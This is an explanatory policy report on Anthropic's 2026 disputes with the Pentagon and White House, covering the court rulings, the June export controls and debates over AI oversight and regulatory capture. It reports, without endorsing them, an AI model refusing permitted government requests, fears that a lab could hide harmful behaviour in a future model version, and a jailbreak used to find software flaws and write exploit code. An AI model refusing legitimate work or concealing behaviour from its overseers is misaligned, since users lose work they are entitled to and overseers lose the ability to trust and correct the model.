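Anthropic argued that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and that the customer may then buy from someone else. This argument did not depend on Anthropic having a right to keep the contract. The company objected that the government had punished it for refusing by using a power meant for use against saboteurs.

The punishment affected Anthropic's business well beyond the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown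 in the spring, but Lin had already suspended the measures on 26 March, so that growth is little evidence of how much revenue Anthropic would have lost under them.

Anthropic also had a good answer to the fear that it might switch Claude off during a battle. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access, change or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon tests and approves it first. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped relying on the risk of a shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a future version.

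That is harder to rule out, because a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version, so if it distrusted the company, it could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier.

The government had two incidents to support its lack of trust in Anthropic, neither of them close to sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

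### The San Francisco ruling

Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on 27 August 2026. Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a global supply chain would let enemies tamper with military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." such a system. Lin concluded that this definition covers secret attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms, and that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by being stubborn in negotiations.

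Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He declared that none were available but did not discuss any, even though the Pentagon could, with Anthropic's help, have stopped using Claude. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

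Lin's finding on free speech went further. A company that claims retaliation has to show three things: the Constitution protected what it said, the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the speech was a substantial reason for that response. If the company shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

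The government argued that it would have. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had got into trouble only after rejecting the contract terms. But the usage restrictions had existed for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

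The officials' own conduct supported her. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. That threat alone proves little, because a negotiator may mention powers he doesn't plan to use. Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain, because he was trying to close a deal with a company he had just described as hostile. In April, the White House was also discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos.

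Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice of the grounds for the designation and no chance to answer them beforehand. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The Washington ruling

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The panel thought possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

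Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk lists sabotage and malicious functions, then ends with the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should imply malice, like the words before it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. Katsas wrote for the majority that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

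The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent some tasks. Reuters quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

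The technical evidence was much the same in both courts, but the majority drew a different conclusion from it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply new versions. It also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had resolved them.

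The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because the contract talks had failed. It excused the lack of earlier notice because the matter was urgent. It also pointed out that Anthropic later had a chance to respond but did not change Hegseth's mind.

The majority's reading fits the different wording of the 2018 law, and judges have good reason to be careful about overruling military decisions during a war. But that reading gives the defense secretary a great deal of power, because it defines supply-chain risk so broadly that a supplier's main protection is the secretary's own judgement. Every software company decides what its product will and won't do, and most can change it in a new version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut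 off a customer that doesn't pay.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse writes that she argued the company "did" meet it, but that would support the majority, so the word "not" is almost certainly missing.

### How both rulings can stand

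| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | A supplier, whether hostile or not |
| Broadest term in the definition | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Decision | Unlawful (Judge Lin, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |
| Did Anthropic's speech lead to the designation? | Yes, as a substantial reason | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

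The two courts reviewed separate designations under separate laws, so Anthropic could win one case and lose the other. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions because section 4713 does not require the supplier to have a bad motive.

The difference in wording between the two laws explains why the courts read them differently, but not why they reached different findings on free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same argument with the same company. Lin found that he was largely punishing Anthropic for what it had said, while the Washington majority found that Anthropic's speech had not caused the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls these findings inconsistent.

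Both decisions remain in force because neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her August ruling, but National Law Review later reported no further action in that case.

### Who can still use Claude

- **The Pentagon** can keep removing Claude from its systems and refuse to buy it.
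- **Pentagon contractors** may not use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Depending on their contracts, they may also have to find out where they use those products, report it and remove them.
- **Civilian agencies** can use Claude, because Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the Washington ruling does not extend to the whole government. They can also lawfully choose another product.
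- **Other private business** with Anthropic is allowed, even for companies that supply the military, because Lin also blocked Hegseth's order against it.

Suppose a company makes radar software for the Pentagon and navigation software for private boats. It can't use Claude to write the radar code, but it can use Claude to write the navigation code. It's harder to decide whether the company can use Claude to plan the shifts of engineers who work on both, because its lawyers will have to check whether that counts as part of performing the Pentagon contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects such administrative uses to need case-by-case decisions.

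The Pentagon kept using Claude for a time after announcing the ban. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. When asked in November whether the department still used Claude, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities" or supply-chain work. In May he had described Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government because it could find and fix software flaws.

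### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling.

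The government opposed the request on 18 November. According to Foretek, it argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions for the full court to settle. That argument is hard to reconcile with the panel's broad reading of the law. National Law Review warned that section 4713 could now apply to any American supplier whose technology restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

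Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) predicted that this one would probably succeed in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Those three cases are limited evidence without knowledge of how often the full court left such rulings in place.

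Lotshaw (2026) reported on 2 December, in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, that the full D.C. Circuit had declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. Four judges said that new government disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date, so the refusal may be a poor guide to Anthropic's chances. The court does not appear to have ruled on Anthropic's request by early December.

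## Does excluding a safety-focused lab weaken public oversight?

Critics of the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic argue that a government damages its own oversight of AI when it excludes a safety-focused lab. The argument combines four claims:

- The government loses sight of a leading model.
- It loses expert staff and joint research.
- Suppliers with fewer limits take the excluded lab's place.
- Other labs learn not to state limits or report problems.

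The events of 2026 provide a partial test of whether excluding a safety-focused lab weakens oversight. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, a former Anthropic researcher lost the top job at CAISI, and an export order led the company to take its newest models offline. Different officials made these decisions, so harm from one is little evidence of harm from the others. The evidence is strongest for the claim about expert staff. The government kept most of its access to Anthropic's models, and there is little evidence so far that other labs are saying less.

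### Access to Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's ban did not end Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, which the Commerce Department described as ongoing two months later. CAISI could also examine the company's work during the worst of the June dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested both Fable 5's launch safeguards and the improved ones that followed, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's summary of a government finding, but it shows that the testers still had access.

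Other officials wanted to use Anthropic's models. In April the company gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was soon negotiating to use it in federal agencies. Three days later Axios reported that the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, was already using it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with the company.

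Although excluded from Pentagon contracts, Anthropic remained involved in policy discussions as well as testing. It says it worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies for about ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order. In September it signed the president's voluntary accord.

But Anthropic may have been unusually hard to exclude. Officials who disliked the company still wanted Mythos because no other model could do the job as well. If the Pentagon barred a lab with a more ordinary model, few other agencies would have a reason to keep talking to that lab, so Anthropic's experience is weak evidence that it would stay in the testing programme.

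The export controls caused the clearest loss of access. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. The NSA may have kept access to some earlier versions. The loss made it harder for the government to check its own networks, but CAISI could still test Anthropic's safeguards.

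When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and computing power for government research. Because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has kept these promises.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Burns lost the top job at CAISI in April 2026 within days of getting it. The Commerce Department thanked him for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still completing his onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

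According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed the request on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. He was reporting an opinion, so the letter adds little evidence about the motive.

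These accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job, but not necessarily on why he lost it. The department gave no reason for changing direction, and its statement fits the Post's explanation.

The White House could have been legitimately concerned about bias, because CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left Anthropic might favour it without meaning to. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity, which removed the financial conflict but not his personal ties. A deputy could have made the decisions about Anthropic for a year or two. Rejecting Burns altogether deprived CAISI of expertise that is hard to find elsewhere, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them.

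CAISI has had no stable leadership since. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration did not say why. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in the month he left, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, without including CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that by November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this arrangement will let politics influence CAISI's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

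Only Burns's removal has a reported connection to Anthropic. CAISI's other problems might have happened anyway, and they weaken the government's oversight of every lab. The episode may also have discouraged other researchers from working for the government, but so far that is only a prediction. CAISI could test it by comparing the number of qualified applicants, and how many turned down offers, before and after April.

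### The nuclear-safeguards project

Anthropic had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to stop people from using Claude to help build such weapons. A company can't do this well alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Together they built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary testing, and the company deployed it on real Claude traffic.

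A filter with that accuracy still needs work. If 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear technology are dangerous, and the filter correctly classifies 96% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones, it will catch 96 dangerous conversations but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. Government specialists can help reduce these false alarms because they know which details would help someone build a weapon.

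Trump's order of 27 February put this project in doubt. In March an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The review covered much more than the filter. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026).

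A judge suspended the president's order later in March, so the department no longer had to cut its ties with the company. The department does not appear to have announced what it decided. The filter runs on Anthropic's systems, so it could have kept working if the project had ended, but the company would have lost the specialists' help in improving it. The review is documented, but any damage to nuclear safeguards is still a prediction.

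### The June export controls

Oversight also depends on whether officials and a lab can deal with problems quickly. On 11 June, two days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. He was worried that someone could jailbreak the models, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that barred foreign nationals from both models without a licence. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

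Much of what the public knows about those two days comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company, who spoke to Axios and Fox Business. Their accounts conflict on nearly every important point.

| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic failed to honour the new executive order | The government had explicitly approved the launch |
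| The jailbreak | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It allowed only routine defensive work |
| The company's first response | It brushed off the concerns | It never refused to fix anything |
| The request to withdraw Fable 5 | Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply | Officials gave no details and wanted the model withdrawn within 90 minutes |
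| Contact with Dario Amodei | Anthropic said its chief executive was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Anthropic later published the more detailed account of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 only denied attackers capabilities they could get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

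Officials had a better complaint about the company's attitude. They had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the executive order, according to Fox Business. They had also recently threatened it with export controls because a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access, and a person close to the company said the threat had not been necessary. When Amazon's warning arrived, officials could not yet know whether the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic had spent years warning about dangerous AI, so it should have expected them to take Amazon's warning seriously.

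Anthropic's senior researchers then went to Washington, and the two sides talked every day. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the government to let the models return, citing international competition and the need to fix weaknesses in networks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

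On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models after what he called an evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

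A White House official told Axios that the June episode was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. Another official said that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance and now felt let down. The Pentagon dispute may have left Anthropic with less goodwill, but these anonymous remarks aren't enough to show how much that mattered.

Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that they were simply punishing Anthropic. Anthropic received a legal order, but only after officials had first made a request, as they did with OpenAI. Amodei resisted that request, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

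When Jassy called, officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first point. By the administration's account, it would score high on the first two. Settling that disagreement would still have required tests, but both sides would have known from the scale which tests to run.

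### Who took over the Pentagon's work

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the ban. Google and xAI were other possible suppliers, since the Pentagon had also given them contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It is therefore fairly certain that a rival gained work when Anthropic lost it, but less clear whether that rival accepted fewer limits.

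OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had not. In a statement quoted by Salem, he said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These terms are very close to the limits Anthropic wanted, but Altman added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. If the contract only repeats the law, it offers no protection against legal surveillance, which is what worried Anthropic.

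OpenAI soon amended the agreement and said the new version prohibited using its models for domestic surveillance. Sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The full contract and a record of how the Pentagon has used the models would help settle the matter.

Even if OpenAI accepted weaker limits, the change may have reduced public oversight less than it seems. Anthropic's limits gave officials a reason to hold back, but gave the company, Congress and the public no way to find out if someone had crossed them.

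### Have other labs gone quiet?

Many people in the industry publicly supported Anthropic. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief within hours of the company's lawsuits. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had also signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Microsoft also filed a brief in support of Anthropic (Microsoft, 2026), although its large sales to the government gave it good reason to stay out of the dispute.

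But the employees were speaking for themselves, and a chilling effect would show up mainly in what their companies do. Staff can sometimes change a company's policy. In 2018 employee protests contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. In 2026 staff pressure did not stop OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and the company's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it. A separate letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and tell workers about similar contracts.

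Labs have weakened some of their safety policies, but the Pentagon dispute is probably not the main reason. Anthropic itself dropped a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI at about the time of the dispute. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, attributes the change to competition and says that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a robust commitment of this kind. Competition could also explain a rival's weaker policy, and would need to be ruled out before blaming the ban.

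The June controls gave labs a different reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks in their own models. A report of one jailbreak had taken a competitor's product off the market for more than two weeks. After June, Anthropic nevertheless promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and invited outside researchers to report new ones. But it was also trying to repair its relationship with officials before selling shares to the public, so its behaviour may not be typical.

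Silence is difficult to measure because a lab that decides not to mention a problem leaves little public evidence. A researcher could look for a chilling effect in several ways:

- **Usage policies.** Compare how labs that want Pentagon contracts changed their stated limits after February 2026 with how similar labs that don't want them changed theirs.
- **Contract drafts.** Look for limits that a lab proposed to the government before the ban and stopped proposing afterwards.
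- **Reports of problems.** Compare what labs report to CAISI with what outsiders find in the same models.
- **Internal messages.** Look for executives who cite Anthropic's treatment as a reason to drop a limit or hold back a report.

Suppose outsiders find 20 serious jailbreaks in a lab's models in the year before June 2026 and 20 in the year after. If the lab had already reported 15 of the first 20 to CAISI but only 5 of the second 20, it was probably either looking less carefully or hiding what it found, and its internal messages could show which.

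The comparison of usage policies may not separate the effect of the ban from that of Hegseth's earlier instruction to put "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. A lab that dropped its limits in March may have been responding to the instruction rather than the ban. The contract drafts would show whether labs had already agreed to those terms in January and February.

### Does a safety reputation earn a lab a special seat?

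One could object to this argument on the grounds that Anthropic is a company with a product to sell, not a guardian of the public. A lab can also keep calling itself safety-focused after abandoning its safety promises. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that led the conversation about AI safety and then seemed reluctant to address a safety concern.

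The objection is right that a government shouldn't give Anthropic easier tests, early warning of new rules or a guaranteed contract for talking about safety more than its competitors do. Officials should decide which labs to test based on what their models can do. If xAI or Meta had built Mythos, the government would have had the same reason to examine it, whatever those companies thought about AI risk.

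That principle also protects Anthropic. The government shouldn't exclude a lab from the testing programme for its opinions, just as it shouldn't admit one for them, and a former Anthropic researcher should face the same conflict-of-interest rules as one from Google. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in March that no other AI company had faced sanctions like Anthropic's. Several agencies ban DeepSeek, for example, but the government had not designated it a supply-chain risk.

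The case against exclusion is much weaker for contracts than for testing. The Pentagon can still choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and another company can often provide a similar product, but only the lab that built an unreleased model can let the government examine it. After June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers, not for a special role for itself.

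## Does working with labs give them too much influence over the rules?

Officials who depend on labs for access and expertise may end up writing the rules that the labs want. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which public rules or agencies come to serve the interests of the industry they regulate. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules to keep new competitors out. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which an industry gets weak rules or lax enforcement.

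Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a lab that persuades legislators to adopt a good rule has not captured them, nor has a lab that lobbies for a bad rule and fails. Capture is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

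### Four channels of influence

A lab can influence which problems officials consider and which solutions they start from. Some of the experts worried about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risk as its models improve, and about the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Officials who start from a lab's policy may discuss how to improve it without asking whether someone else should set the limits. Companies also argue that regulation would help China win an AI race. President Trump gave a similar reason for calling off the first signing of his testing order.

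**Controlling information.** Labs know far more about their models than officials do, and they can choose what to share. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers seek expertise from the people who have it, but that the dominant technology companies "are not disinterested". A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them best, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

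People move between government and business. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs before he became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI company. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. The European Commission chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, who came from business, as its AI envoy. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, a statement from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, quotes a campaigner who says Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry, which is not a finding of wrongdoing.

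**Lobbying and campaign money.** Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed new political spending groups in 2025, with pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

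Labs and their investors have paid for both sides of the argument over regulation. Comparing the two sides' spending fairly would require the final totals for the 2026 elections, including money given to non-profit groups that don't have to name their donors. Even those totals wouldn't show how much influence each side gained. Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, for example, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously in 2025.

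### How strong is the evidence of capture?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
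|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These numbers measure what worried the experts, not how often each method changed a policy. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence it had. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the United States had any general-purpose AI rules to enforce. Wei and colleagues warn against using their results to predict what would happen once such rules exist.

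Birhane and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion. They studied 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common involved shaping public debate and getting around existing laws. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Journalists are more likely to report a dispute over lobbying than a routine meeting in which a company explains how a test works, so a count of news stories can't show which is more common.

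### Should labs help write the rules?

Critics of industry influence may accept that governments need to talk to labs. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, objects to giving the companies a special role: "Big Tech cannot be seen as just another stakeholder." Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the leading American companies cannot set the rules alone. A government that agrees can still ask a lab what a test costs or whether a safeguard is possible, but it would decide how much risk to accept and write the requirement itself.

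The best reply is that officials who don't understand a technology write rules that fail. Wei and colleagues interviewed a foundation grantmaker who gave the example of Facebook advertisers using racial targeting for housing adverts. Housing discrimination was already illegal, but such violations could continue for as long as ten years "because the enforcement community didn't understand what was happening".

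AI rules can fail in the same way. A law that required a safety test only shortly before release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also evade a badly written rule. If a law covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, a developer might train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and stay below the limit. An engineer from a lab could warn officials about this loophole, but might not if the lab planned to use it.

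*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI policy, suggests that many of them would separate technical help from self-regulation. They gave an average score of 1.95 to the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. As a way to keep AI rules adaptable, they gave developing standards with industry 3.56, nearly as much as the 3.61 they gave basing rules on risk. The first score measures agreement and the other two measure usefulness, so comparing them is only a rough guide.

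In practice, a government can't completely separate labs' evidence from rule-writing. If a lab says that a proposed audit would cost $20 million, officials may drop it, even though a simpler one might cost $2 million. Officials need someone outside the lab who can check the estimate.

### The dispute over the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good test of these arguments because labs had a formal role in drafting it. Drafting began in September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. Developers of general-purpose models could also attend separate workshops with the experts who led the working groups.

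Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their account on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. They report that about 350 other organisations could not attend the companies' workshops and did not receive the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on which the officials would answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.

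Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but a company with a large policy staff and access to the drafters can have more influence than dozens of small charities.

The code also changed in ways the companies wanted. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft did so. A duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act urged the Commission to reject the code if it did not protect society from serious risks.

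The wording is strong evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least used the same source, but weaker evidence that their request caused the change. The second draft had already divided risks into mandatory and optional ones, and the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code (Euronews, 2025).

The AI Act itself gave model developers the leading role in drafting and, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, gave other participants a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Commission included civil society without being required to. The separate workshops were therefore legal, though not necessarily fair to the other participants.

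The code was voluntary and officials needed the companies to sign it, which also gave the companies an unusual bargaining advantage. An anonymous participant from civil society said the code would be "a joke" if they didn't sign. Meta refused to sign. Companies that signed got easier supervision under the AI Act, so changes they had won during drafting could also reduce what they had to do to get it.

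A separate dispute concerned the consultants who helped the Commission organise the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, also helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members. The consultants mostly managed meetings, but they also summarised written comments for the drafters, and a summary can leave out an argument. Campaigners took the matter to the Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, thought such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

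It is also unclear who checks the code against the law. The AI Act requires developers to keep information about the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some cases. When a member of the European Parliament complained, the Commission said it had no power to assess individual parts of the code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) records that the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. If the Commission is right, a company could, during drafting, win an exemption that legislators never approved, and officials could only accept or reject the code as a whole.

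### Is safety advocacy a way to keep out competitors?

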